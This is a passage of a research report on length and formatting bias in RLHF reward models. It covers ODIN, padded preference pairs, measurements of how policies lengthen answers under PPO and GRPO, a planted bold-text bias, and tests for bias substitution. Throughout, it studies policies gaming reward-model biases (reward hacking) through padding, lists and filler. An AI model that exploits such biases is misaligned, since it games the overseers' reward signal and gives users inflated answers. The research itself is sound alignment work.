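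ODIN, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, one for quality and one for length. Training fits their sum to the recorded preferences, encourages the length output to correlate with token count, and discourages the quality output from doing so. The developer then uses only the quality output as the reward.

This removes more than the effect of padding. Suppose that the quality output follows the toy model, q = a·c + b·ℓ, and that longer responses contain more useful content on average, so that c = kℓ + e. Here e is the content that length doesn't predict. Then:

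q = a·e + (ak + b)ℓ

The quality output q is uncorrelated with length only if b = −ak, so it must penalise length whenever longer answers usually contain more.

For example, let a = 1 and suppose 20 extra words usually add one unit of content, so k = 0.05. The penalty is 0.05 points per word. If we add 27 words of padding to the short Jupiter answer, its score falls by 1.35 points. If we instead add a 27-word explanation with the usual amount of content, the explanation earns 1.35 points and the penalty cancels them. A tie label on a correctly padded pair trains the model toward b = 0, where the padding would not change the score and the explanation would raise it by 1.35 points.

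Corrections that fit a line or curve to scores and lengths have the same problem, because they subtract everything that length predicts, including the credit that fuller answers deserve. This may partly explain why the regression correction that Shinoda and colleagues tested turned a preference for elaborate answers into a preference for plain ones. Padded pairs should avoid this because they hold content constant.

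The existing results don't show this advantage clearly. Kim and colleagues built their own version of ODIN on OpenLLaMA-3B. It scored 46.3% on the Arena test and 49.6% on RewardBench, close to the 49.3% and 50.6% of the reward model fully trained on edited pairs. ODIN needed no edited text, while the edited pairs took about 945,000 rewrites. On RewardBench-2, ODIN averaged 21.9%, against 27.6% for the model trained on edited pairs. Most of that difference came from Factuality and Safety, where the content edits could explain the gap as easily as the padding.

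Changing a trained reward model's internals takes even fewer resources. Of the two methods described earlier that do this, Shinoda and colleagues' neuron method hardly helped with length. Fein and colleagues' method worked better on mathematics, but it still depends on lengthened text and on how well the editor preserved its content.

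## What kind of verbosity does a policy produce when it is optimised?

Developers build padded pairs to imitate natural verbosity, the excess length that a policy produces itself. Answers grew longer during RLHF, and Singhal and colleagues' *A Long Way to Go* (2023) traced this growth mainly to the reward models. Researchers had noticed it from 2020 onwards, but most had dismissed it as a quirk of proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

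### How much of the reward came with length?

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models and policies, all based on Llama-7B, in three settings. WebGPT has open-ended questions with human preferences. Stack has technical questions, with preferences inferred from upvotes. RLCD has conversations with two replies by a language model, which was told to be helpful in one and unhelpful in the other.

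To separate length from other improvements, they grouped the outputs by length into 20-token bands and compared the rewards before and after PPO within each band. Averaging these differences, giving more weight to bands with more outputs, estimates how much the reward rose among answers of similar length.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
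| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Total gain in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Gain at similar length | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.25 |
| Share of the gain at similar length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The WebGPT figure is unreliable because the lengths before and after PPO hardly overlapped, so there was little to compare within each band. Singhal and colleagues repeated the training with three times the β penalty, which kept the average length to 120 tokens. The share rose to 15.1%, which is still low. Stack answers were limited to about 256 tokens, so the policy soon could not lengthen them further and had to increase reward in other ways.

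The rest of the gain came with length, but some of it may have been a reward for extra useful information rather than padding. The figures show that the policies gained relatively little reward by writing better answers of the same length, at least on WebGPT and RLCD.

### What happens if length is the only reward?

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that ignores content:

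R(y) = 1 − |ℓ/L − 1|

Here ℓ is the answer's length and L is the target length, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. A WebGPT answer of 78 tokens would get a reward of 0.5 and one of 156 tokens would get 1, regardless of content. As a simpler comparison, the researchers also sampled eight answers from the starting policy and kept the longest.

The table gives average lengths and win rates against the starting policy. The judges were language models prompted to imitate human annotators, and they compared answers to 500 questions per setting.

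| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the reward model | 230 tokens, 58% | 257 tokens, 58% | 94 tokens, 63% |
| PPO with the length formula | 118 tokens, 56% | 252 tokens, 59% | 98 tokens, 64% |
| The same without the β penalty | 167 tokens, 53% | 248 tokens, 58% | 163 tokens, 51% |
| Longest of eight samples | 141 tokens, 48% | 249 tokens, 57% | 117 tokens, 52% |

Training on the length formula worked about as well as training on the reward models. Even if the judges preferred long answers, that wouldn't fully explain the result, because training also changed something besides length. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight samples averaged 141 tokens and won 48%.

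Singhal and colleagues suggest that the β penalty made the difference. Repetitive or broken text is improbable under the starting policy, so it incurs a large penalty, and describing things more fully may be the least penalised way to lengthen an answer. They didn't test this by analysing the text, but the weaker results on WebGPT and RLCD without the penalty fit the explanation. If it is right, even a reward based only on length can produce extra words that look like content.

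### Later measurements

Length still grows under newer reward models. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) optimised two Qwen3 models against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a 2025 reward model. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat prompts, the 8-billion-parameter policy's answers grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens and its score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. On AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, the smaller policy's answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens and its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

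Most of the extra length was unnecessary. Li and colleagues multiplied each reward by a factor that shrank as an answer grew longer relative to other answers to the same prompt. With this change, the larger policy scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard-Auto with answers averaging only 1,178 tokens.

The reward model comes from the same family as the Skywork models that penalised lengthened maths solutions in Fein and colleagues' tests. Evidently, a reward model can penalise length that an editor adds to a maths solution and still lead a policy to double the length of its chat answers.

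Not all growth in length is a response to length bias, however. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), which describes a reasoning model, reports that length rose rapidly during RLHF, but mostly in the reasoning before the final answer. The paper distinguishes this growth from reward hacking because the reward model judged only the final answer. Token counts that combine reasoning and answer therefore can't measure natural verbosity.

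Optimisation doesn't always make answers longer. Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on harmlessness, and its scores fell slightly with length (correlation about −0.3). PPO with this reward model didn't lengthen the answers. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), training on an outcome reward shrank length towards zero, while training on a richer reward increased it without limit once the researchers removed the length penalty.

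### Why the extra words are usually fluent

Optimisation favours answers that the starting policy already writes fairly often and that the reward model overrates. We can see this in the objective that RLHF usually maximises, the reward minus the β penalty. The policy that maximises it is:

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Optimisation multiplies the starting policy's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on the reward. Suppose two longer versions of the Jupiter answer each score 0.5 points above the short one. One adds a sentence about Jupiter's moons, while the other calls Earth "the planet Earth, our home planet". If β is 0.1, the probability of each longer version relative to the short answer rises by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

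If the starting policy wrote the version with moons one hundredth as often as the short answer, the optimised policy would write it about 1.5 times as often as the short answer. If the starting policy wrote the clumsy version one millionth as often as the short answer, the optimised policy would write it only once for every 6,700 short answers. The reward model overrates both versions by the same amount, but users would rarely see the clumsy one.

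Best-of-N selection has a similar limit. With 64 samples, a form of verbosity that appears in 1% of answers will be available to choose 47% of the time, while one that appears in one in a million answers will almost never be available.

What counts as fluent depends on the policy's earlier training. One of Singhal and colleagues' Stack policies, which had learned from forum posts, ended an answer with a useless "Edit:" note of the kind people often add after posting.

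Li and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which depends more directly on the policy's own samples. It generates a group of answers to each prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. *Cliff* (2026) shows that when the reward is for correctness, GRPO pushes towards longer answers only if the correct samples are longer than the incorrect ones.

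The same reasoning applies to a reward model's scores. The pressure on length has the same sign as the covariance between score and length within the group. For the toy reward model r = a·c + b·ℓ, that is:

Cov(r, ℓ) = a·Cov(c, ℓ) + b·Var(ℓ)

The first term is positive whenever the policy's longer samples contain more useful content, and the second comes from length bias. Labelling padded pairs as ties can bring b to zero, but the first term would remain, so answers could keep growing even under a perfectly length-invariant reward model.

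The training algorithm can also favour longer answers, as *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues of GRPO. The original form of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens, so it penalises each token of a bad 2,000-token answer half as much as each token of an equally bad 1,000-token answer. The objective Li and colleagues give omits this division, so this effect probably didn't cause the doubling in their experiment.

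### A policy that learned to use bold text

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained a reward model to prefer bold text and lists, and observed policies exploiting that preference. They started with 71,600 comparisons and removed those containing bold text or lists. They then added pairs in which a formatted response won against the same response without formatting. These pairs amounted to 0.7% of the data for bold text and 1.4% for lists. The resulting reward model preferred the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 83% of the time and the list version 80% of the time.

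They used this reward model to train a Llama-3-8B policy in three ways: direct preference optimisation (DPO), iterative DPO and PPO. DPO trains a policy directly on comparisons, in this case between the policy's own answers, ranked by the reward model. Iterative DPO repeats this with fresh samples from the updated policy. The last column gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which is the win rate against a reference model after a statistical correction for length.

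| Policy | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 0.37% | 26.96% | 10.2% |
| DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.42% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.06% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.76% |

Bold text was rare at first, but iterative DPO made it about 70 times more common. DPO and iterative DPO used the same number of prompts, so repeated sampling probably explains the difference. When one round of training makes bold text more common, the next round's samples contain more of it for the reward model to favour.

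Zhang, Xiong and colleagues argue that policies exploit formatting because it is easier to change than the quality of an answer. But the win rates also rose, so the policies seem to have both improved and exploited the bias. This makes natural verbosity hard to isolate, because the same training step can reinforce both a better explanation and the unnecessary headings around it.

The effect didn't depend entirely on the planted bias. In another experiment, a reward model trained without the extra pairs scored bold text higher only 57.5% of the time and lists 51% of the time, but DPO with this reward model increased the use of both. Best-of-N selection had a smaller effect than training. With the planted bias, choosing the best of 256 samples from a policy that already used a lot of formatting raised the share of responses with bold text from 42.8% to 51.9%, and with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

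### Forms of natural verbosity

The extra length takes at least six forms. Most of the examples below come from answers that Singhal and colleagues' policies generated after PPO, but the example of a restated question was written for illustration.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Further points of marginal use | A list of Sesame Street toys grows to include Kermit the Frog and Miss Piggy |
| Lists and headings | An answer about Korean speech has bold labels such as "Tone" |
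| Repeated summaries | A last sentence begins "Overall" and gives the answer again |
| Restated questions | "You ask which planet is the largest" |
| Caveats | An answer about closed eyes adds that some people still see ghostly shapes |
| Vague elaboration | Spas let people "unwind in both physical and emotional ways" |

Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) give the most detailed coding of such forms in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, a study of what they call verbosity compensation. They asked 14 language models questions whose correct answers had at most three words, and told the models to be as concise as possible. They counted any response longer than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o was verbose 29.39% of the time on average, from 15% on one dataset to 50.4% on another.

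They then sorted verbose responses by hand into five types: ambiguity, repeating the question, listing several possible answers, unnecessary detail and unnecessary formatting. The mix varied widely with the task. For Gemini-1.5-flash, repeating the question made up 67.86% of the cases on general-knowledge questions, while listing several answers made up 47.62% on questions about research papers.

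We can learn little from these percentages about the answers that padded pairs imitate, because the researchers coded only verbose responses that were not fully correct. In one, a model asked for the size of a dataset replied "It is very large" instead of 3029, which is closer to evasion than to padding. Verbose responses also tended to come with greater model uncertainty, which suggests a cause other than the reward model. A model may be verbose because it lacks the information to answer, and making the reward length-invariant wouldn't supply that information.

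Newer studies use more ordinary requests. In *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) gave 76 models 304 prompts that called for very short replies, such as a capital city or a one-line command. They counted the characters beyond a minimal correct answer, and the median excess varied about tenfold across models. The excess they describe includes restated prompts, generic caveats and stock openings, along with headings, explanations and duplicate code around one-line commands. Their measure counts every extra character as excess, including explanations that some users might welcome.

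*When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) compared models' answers to questions about hardware design languages with the human answers that askers had accepted. It classed 65.7% of the models' answers as redundant, compared with 4.4% of the human ones, and 69.1% as verbose, compared with 5.8%. The redundancy was mostly alternative solutions, and the verbosity was mostly background and long summaries. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of released models, groups similar habits into stock framing, praise, and excessive elaboration, which includes caveats and restatements.

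These four studies describe finished models, so they can't show which habits came from optimisation. The before-and-after comparisons by Singhal and colleagues, Li and colleagues, and Zhang, Xiong and colleagues measure length or formatting but don't count other forms of verbosity. The evidence that optimisation adds caveats, summaries and further points is therefore mostly a handful of printed examples.

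### One verbose answer, sentence by sentence

In one of Singhal and colleagues' examples, a user asks why adults don't roll out of bed, adding that they know there are exceptions. Before PPO, the policy answered in one 29-word sentence that credited muscle memory. After PPO, it wrote 176 words. The table paraphrases each sentence and gives the padding family that comes closest to covering it.

| Sentence after PPO | Words | What it does | Closest padding family |
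|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle control and awareness keep adults in place | 25 | Answers the question | None |
| Moving in one's sleep is uncomfortable, so a sleeper would wake first | 27 | Adds a doubtful reason | None |
| Falling out of bed could hurt someone who falls out of bed | 27 | Goes in a circle | Repetition |
| Some people choose to keep still, and so avoid moving | 31 | Adds a doubtful reason, then repeats it | Redundant phrases, for the last 10 words |
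| Some medical conditions cause movement at night | 27 | Gives an exception | Redundant caveat, in part |
| Medication or lifestyle changes could help | 12 | Gives advice nobody requested | None |
| Overall, it is mostly a matter of choice and comfort | 27 | Sums up, but changes the answer | Repetition, in form only |

The first sentence replaces the original answer, and the other six add 151 words. If we count the circular sentence, the repeated clause, the whole caveat and the whole summary, the padding families cover 91 of those words, or 60%. But the caveat isn't entirely redundant, because the user had mentioned exceptions without naming any. The summary isn't purely repetition either, because muscle control, rather than choice, was the explanation in the first sentence.

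If we leave out the summary and count only the caveat's opening phrase, "It should also be noted that", the total falls to 43 words, or 28%. Most of the other words are new claims, some of them doubtful, so an editor following an instruction to add no information would not have written them.

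## Which kinds of padding carry over to the verbosity of an optimised policy?

None of the studies discussed here trained a reward model on a single padding family and then optimised a policy against it, so they provide no direct evidence on which families carry over. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who trained reward models on several families at once, and from RRM, which uses no padding.

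### Shorter answers after training on edited pairs

Kim and colleagues optimised policies with PPO against several reward models. Every policy started from the same OpenLLaMA-3B model, fine-tuned to imitate answers from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. The table gives AlpacaEval results against Llama-2-7B-chat, averaged over three runs.

| Policy | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Average length |
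|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B without further training | 8.47% | 9.94% | 1,385 |
| After imitating ShareGPT | 16.97% | 25.71% | 2,061 |
| PPO with the baseline reward model | 18.97% | 28.45% | 2,048 |
| PPO with ODIN | 12.19% | 11.34% | 1,026 |
| PPO with the baseline after full training on edited pairs | 36.06% | 30.69% | 1,072 |
| PPO with a new reward model trained on edited pairs | 37.18% | 32.55% | 1,118 |

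The last two rows follow the paper's individual-run results. Its main table has them the other way round, but the two policies are so similar that this hardly matters. The lengths are probably in characters, which AlpacaEval normally counts, although the paper describes them as token counts. The starting policy was trained on texts of at most 512 tokens, so an average answer of 2,000 tokens would be surprising.

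Training on edited pairs roughly doubled the length-controlled win rate and nearly halved the length of responses. The difference in win rate is too large to be noise, since the three runs with the baseline reward model scored between 16.9% and 20.3%, while the six runs with the retrained ones scored between 34.5% and 39.4%. The ordinary win rate rose by only two to four points, so much of the length-controlled gain comes from the correction for shorter responses.

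Kim and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B in place of Llama-2. All the win rates fell, but the main policies ranked in much the same order. With Llama-3.1, for example, the length-controlled win rate rose from 7.1% to 12.5% and the ordinary win rate from 8.4% to 9.4%.

The ODIN policy wrote answers of about the same length and did much worse, so short answers alone don't explain the gain. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers trained the ODIN policy with different software and settings.

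A bigger problem is that the untreated reward model had not made the answers longer, since they averaged 2,061 characters before PPO and 2,048 after it. The excess length came from imitating ShareGPT. The experiment therefore shows that the new reward models can shorten a wordy policy's answers, but it doesn't test whether they can stop a policy from becoming wordy during optimisation.

It is also unclear why the answers became so much shorter. A length-invariant reward does not reward a policy for removing harmless padding. Since length fell, the policy's longer samples must have scored lower than its shorter ones. Those lower scores may have been accurate, because a 3-billion-parameter model has more chances to make mistakes or ramble in a long answer.

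The unpadded half of the training data may also have contributed to the shortening, because some of its losing responses had empty sentences in place of necessary details. Such pairs train a reward model to penalise filler directly, so we can't tell how much the padding contributed, let alone any one family of padding.

### Shorter answers without any padding

RRM, which adds answers written for other prompts, shortened policies' answers by a similar proportion. Liu and colleagues used each reward model for best-of-N selection, with 8 or 64 samples, and for DPO. For DPO, Gemma-2-9B wrote five answers to each prompt, and the policy trained on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and average lengths in characters.

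| Reward model | Use | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Best of 8 | 36.87% | 50.14% | 3,072 |
| RRM | Best of 8 | 47.68% | 53.19% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | Best of 64 | 40.52% | 57.62% | 2,992 |
| RRM | Best of 64 | 62.82% | 63.03% | 1,770 |
| Ordinary | DPO | 33.46% | 41.07% | 2,416 |
| ODIN | DPO | 48.29% | 37.13% | 1,559 |
| RRM | DPO | 52.49% | 43.31% | 1,723 |
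| RRM without ties | DPO | 51.73% | 43.24% | 1,722 |

The best-of-N results are good evidence about natural text because all the candidates were unedited policy outputs. With RRM, going from 8 to 64 samples raised the ordinary win rate by ten points without changing the average length, so the reward model was selecting better answers rather than longer ones. It might still have a mild preference for short answers, which we could check by comparing the length of its choices with the average length of all the samples.

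The tie labels contributed almost nothing. When Liu and colleagues left out the pairs of off-topic answers, the length changed by one character and the length-controlled win rate fell by less than a point. The score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, rose from 8.31 to 8.44. Nearly all of the benefit came from pairs in which an on-topic answer beat an off-topic one. Ties between a response and its padded version could still be useful, since they compare relevant answers. But a padding method has to do better than pairing on-topic answers with off-topic ones, which needs no editor, and Kim and colleagues compared theirs only with ODIN.

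CROME, which uses both rewritten answers and ties, also improved best-of-N selection on several benchmarks, including safety prompts and grade-school mathematics. These results provide little evidence about verbosity, because a refusal or a correct maths answer can be short or long.

### How a reward model can learn the editor's phrases instead

A reward model can score padded responses correctly by detecting the padding, without becoming less sensitive to length. In Kim and colleagues' printed examples, at least four of the six length edits of the answer about a musician's albums contain the word "indeed", which isn't in the original. If this is typical, a reward model could use "indeed" as a sign that GPT-4o-mini edited the text.

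In just over half of their training pairs, an unedited response beat a version that GPT-4o-mini had made worse, so penalising GPT-4o-mini's style would have been a useful shortcut for the reward model. ShareGPT consists largely of ChatGPT's answers, which may contain similar phrases. Some of the shortening under PPO could therefore have come from the policy avoiding those phrases and the sentences around them.

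The toy reward model with an extra term for recognised padding can show how much this might matter. Suppose there are K padding families and each has its own term:

r = a·c + b·ℓ + g₁p₁ + … + g_K p_K

Here pₖ is the number of words of padding from family k. A tie label pushes b + gₖ to zero, either by lowering b, which reduces length bias everywhere, or by lowering gₖ, which affects only family k.

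Suppose that b starts at b₀, every gₖ starts at zero, and the training pairs contain equal amounts of each family. All the pairs affect b, but only one pair in K affects any particular gₖ, so gradient descent changes b by K times as much as each gₖ. When the scores are tied:

b = b₀/(K + 1)

With one family, half of the original length bias remains for any text that doesn't look like that family. With four families, a fifth remains, and with eight, a ninth. The exact fractions depend on simplifications such as the same learning rate for every parameter, but it makes sense that more families leave less bias. Length is the only thing all the families share, so a more varied training set makes it harder to fit the labels without reducing length bias.

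Variety may not be enough if the developer also trains on ordinary comparisons in which longer answers usually win. Those comparisons push b back up, and the gₖ terms can fall to compensate. In this toy model, training could end with every padded pair tied and b at its original value, however many families it used. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by training their reward models only on edited pairs, but developers who mix padded pairs into a normal preference dataset would face it.

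Joshi and He (2022), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a related problem in text classifiers trained on texts that people had edited slightly to change the correct label. The edited features were useful to learn, but the training could stop a classifier from learning other useful features that nobody had edited. It could also strengthen existing spurious correlations. Joshi and He blame the low diversity of the edits. Padding differs in that it changes a feature that should not matter, but padding with little variety creates a similar risk.

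### How a policy can move to another form

Even if a reward model learns to ignore some forms of verbosity, optimisation may increase the others. Suppose a policy gives a short answer 80% of the time, a version with filler 10% of the time, and a version with unnecessary extra points 10% of the time. The reward model overrates both longer versions by 0.3, and β is 0.1. Optimisation then multiplies the probability of each longer version, relative to the short one, by e³, or about 20.

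| Answer | Before optimisation | After, with both forms overrated | After, with only further points overrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 80% | 17% | 28% |
| With filler | 10% | 42% | 3% |
| With further points | 10% | 42% | 69% |

Training on filler almost eliminates filler, but the total share of verbose answers falls only from 83% to 72%. Answers padded with further points become much more common, although the reward model scores them exactly as before. Probabilities must add up to 100%, so when one overrated form becomes less common, the remaining answers gain probability in proportion to how likely they already were. A developer who counted only filler phrases would overestimate how well the training had worked.

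### Which families look most like natural verbosity?

Without a direct test, we can only judge each family of padding by how closely it resembles the verbosity that policies produce. It seems to matter whether a policy readily writes that kind of text and whether a reward model could recognise the padding by a few stock phrases. The ratings below are inferences from the examples and surveys described earlier, not measurements.

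| Padding family | Closest natural form | Does a policy write it readily? | Likely carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded repetition | Repeated summaries | Yes | Good |
| Filler | Stock openings and closings | Yes | Good for similar phrases, poor for length in general |
| Restating the question | Restated questions | Sometimes | Good, but it saves few words |
| Change of format | Lists and headings | Yes | Good for formatting, poor for length |
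| Paraphrase | General wordiness | Sometimes | Fair |
| Redundant caveats | Caveats | Yes, but often with some information | Fair |
| Hedging | Caveats, in part | Probably less often after optimisation | Poor |
| Redundant phrases | Clumsy wording | Rarely | Poor |

Reworded repetition seems the most promising kind of padding because policies often end an answer by restating it. An editor could imitate this closely by adding a final summary that rewords the answer, and varying the summary's opening words so that the reward model doesn't just learn to penalise "Overall". Exact copies are less useful because a fluent policy seldom repeats a sentence word for word.

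When the padding is filler, a reward model that learns the editor's phrases is doing part of what the developer wants. If the policy also writes "I hope this information is useful", a reward model that has learned to ignore that sentence removes one incentive to write it. The policy itself may be the best editor for this purpose, since its filler is more likely to match what it will produce under optimisation.

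Paraphrase spreads the extra words across the whole response, so the reward model has fewer stock phrases to recognise and may have to rely less on length itself. But paraphrases are more likely to change the content, so a developer would have to discard more of them.

Redundant phrases are easy to produce and check, but the β penalty keeps them rare in a policy's answers. Including them in a training mixture could still help, because each added kind of padding makes it harder for the reward model to memorise them all.

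Hedging may be the kind of padding that carries over least, because optimisation probably makes policies hedge less. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that reward models favour expressed confidence and penalise correct answers that contain hedges. If so, training pairs padded with hedges would correct for something the policy was not doing.

None of the padding families includes extra points that are only marginally useful, although such points made up much of the added text in the answer about rolling out of bed. These points change the content, so a tie label would not suit them. The developer would have to ask people whether the extra point was worth reading, and the answer would depend on the prompt.

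Vague elaboration has no exact counterpart either. Bharadwaj and colleagues' vagueness edits come closest, but they remove details, whereas a verbose policy may keep the details and add vague sentences around them.

### What a fixed test set can't show

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that testing on padded and natural responses can't answer this question in general, however large the test set. After a correction for one bias, no score calculated from a fixed set of answers can always show whether the correction removed the bias, moved the problem to another feature or made the optimised policy worse, even if the developer knows the true quality of every answer.

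The reason is that optimisation starts from a particular policy, and the effect of a correction depends on how features vary together in that policy's answers. To see this, add a term for how confident an answer sounds to the toy reward model:

r = a·c + b·ℓ + h·s

Here s is confidence, and a correction removes the term b·ℓ. The proof uses normally distributed features, for which optimisation changes each feature's average by that feature's covariance with the reward, divided by β. Removing b·ℓ therefore changes average content by −b·Cov(c, ℓ)/β and average confidence by −b·Cov(s, ℓ)/β.

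The next table applies these formulas to four starting policies, with b equal to β. The numbers are illustrative. Each change is measured from a policy optimised before the correction to one optimised after it.

| Starting policy | Cov(c, ℓ) | Cov(s, ℓ) | Change in content | Change in confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | 0 | Success |
| B | −0.3 | −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | Better content, but also more confidence |
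| C | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | Worse content and more confidence |
| D | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0 | Worse content |

In policy A, longer answers tend to contain less useful content, so removing the reward for length improves the policy. In policy D, longer answers tend to contain more useful content, so the length bias had been helping. In B and C, longer answers also tend to sound less confident, so removing the reward raises confidence. All four cases use the same reward model, correction and test set, so the test scores are identical.

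*Reward Bias Substitution* calls outcome C "reward bias substitution" and outcome D "overcorrection". Outcome B is a contaminated success, and it is the easiest outcome to mistake for a real success because quality does improve.

A reward model's accuracy on a fixed test set still partly predicts how good the resulting policy will be. The same paper describes an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which the rank correlation between reward models' accuracy on RewardBench and how well their policies did was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO.

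The theorem also doesn't deal specifically with padded pairs. Its proof subtracts a term from the reward, and the researchers say only that they expect the conclusion to extend to methods that train a policy directly on altered preference data. The reasoning should apply to padding too, because a test set of padded pairs gives no information about how length and content vary together in a particular policy's answers.

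A companion theorem shows that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by comparing samples from policies optimised before and after the correction. The theorem is almost true by definition, because the changes in those samples define the outcomes. It also requires the developer to know the samples' true quality and to choose in advance which other features to measure. Still, it identifies the right data to collect. The researchers surveyed 30 published methods for reducing bias and found that none reported all of that data.

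### A correction that worked on average but not within prompts

*Reward Bias Substitution* also gives a practical example of a correction that passes its own test. The researchers took a published method that fits a smooth curve to reward model scores and response lengths, then subtracts the curve from the scores. They applied it to the five reward models in the table near the start of this report, with 64 answers from Llama-3.2-1B to each prompt.

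On AlpacaEval, the correction reduced the average size of the pooled correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N selection only compares answers to the same prompt, and the average size of the within-prompt correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116 on AlpacaEval and from 0.076 to 0.096 on GSM8K. The table gives the within-prompt correlations for each reward model.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after |
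|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

The correlation became stronger in seven of the ten cases. DeBERTa, which started with the strongest bias, was the only reward model that improved on both sets of prompts.

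Differences between prompts could explain this. Suppose one prompt needs about 50 words and its answers score about 1, while another needs 400 words and its answers score about 3. A line fitted to all the scores rises by 2 points over 350 words. Subtracting it lowers an answer's score by 0.11 points relative to an answer to the same prompt that is 20 words shorter, even if the reward model had scored the two equally. On GSM8K, the hardest problems may have both the longest solutions and the lowest scores. The line would then slope downwards, and subtracting it would favour longer solutions to the same problem.

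The effect on the chosen answers was mostly small. On AlpacaEval, answers chosen by the corrected reward models won between 48.2% and 51.2% of length-controlled comparisons with answers chosen by the uncorrected models. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where the accuracy of the answers chosen by AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

The researchers also tested Fein and colleagues' method, using long and short responses to the same prompt to estimate the direction to remove. On AlpacaEval, this brought the within-prompt correlation with length closer to zero for all five reward models, and the chosen answers improved for four of them. For the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the correlation shrank from −0.061 to −0.011, but the new choices won only 46.2% of comparisons.

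Padded pairs should avoid confusing differences between prompts with the effect of length, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. But developers could still make this mistake when they test the reward model. A plot of reward against length for a whole benchmark, like those Kim and colleagues use to show that their training worked, can look flat even if the reward model still favours longer answers to each prompt.

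### An experiment that would decide the question

A developer could measure how well padding carries over by leaving out one family at a time. With eight families, the developer would train eight reward models, each on seven families. Two more reward models would serve as controls, one trained on all eight families and the other on the same number of ordinary comparisons. Every padded training set should contain the same total amount of padding, so that leaving out a family changes only the variety.

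The experiment needs an untreated reward model that makes a policy verbose. Li and colleagues' setup would work because their policy's answers doubled in length during optimisation. The experiment would then apply three tests to each reward model.

The developer adds padding from the family left out of training to new responses, preferably with a different editor, and measures how much the score changes per 100 words. Suppose the untreated reward model adds 0.5 points, and the retrained one adds nothing for the families used in training but 0.2 points for the one left out. Retraining then removed 0.3 of the 0.5 points for that family, so 60% of the improvement carried over. If the reward model had learned only the editor's phrases, the figure would be close to zero.

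The developer could sample from policies at several strengths of optimisation, starting with best-of-N selection at N = 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, which requires no policy training. Selection moves the policy from its starting point by a KL divergence of at most log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for N = 4 and 3.17 for N = 64. To optimise further, the developer could train a few policies with PPO or GRPO at different values of β. At each strength, annotators would count summaries, caveats, further points and other forms of verbosity separately, because total length alone would not reveal a shift from one form to another. They would also judge whether the answers had improved.

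*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends measuring confidence and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) as well as length, and using at least two starting policies from different model families. In the four-policy example above, the starting policy alone determined whether the correction succeeded, so a correction that works with one policy might not work with another.

The developer collects verbose answers from a policy optimised against the untreated reward model. People delete everything redundant from each answer, and others check that no information was lost. If a retrained reward model still scores the original above the shortened version, it is still rewarding the policy's own padding. Deleting points that are correct but unnecessary does remove information, so those deletions need a separate set, in which people judge which version is better.

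The missing-family and deletion tests are most useful together:

| Missing family | Redundancy deleted from policy answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still rewarded | Still rewarded | The reward model learned to recognise the padding it had seen |
| No longer rewarded | Still rewarded | It learned to ignore editors' padding but not the policy's |
| Still rewarded | No longer rewarded | The missing family has little to do with natural verbosity |
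| No longer rewarded | No longer rewarded | The training carried over to both |

With 500 pairs, the developer could measure to within about 4.4 percentage points how often a reward model scores the longer version higher. The developer would need more pairs to detect smaller differences between families, and several training runs to separate those differences from chance.

The deletion test can also rank the families. If reward models trained without reworded repetition still favour the policy's long answers, while those trained without redundant phrases do not, then training on repetition does more to reduce that preference. A family could be easy for a reward model to learn and still make no difference to this result, in which case a developer could leave it out.

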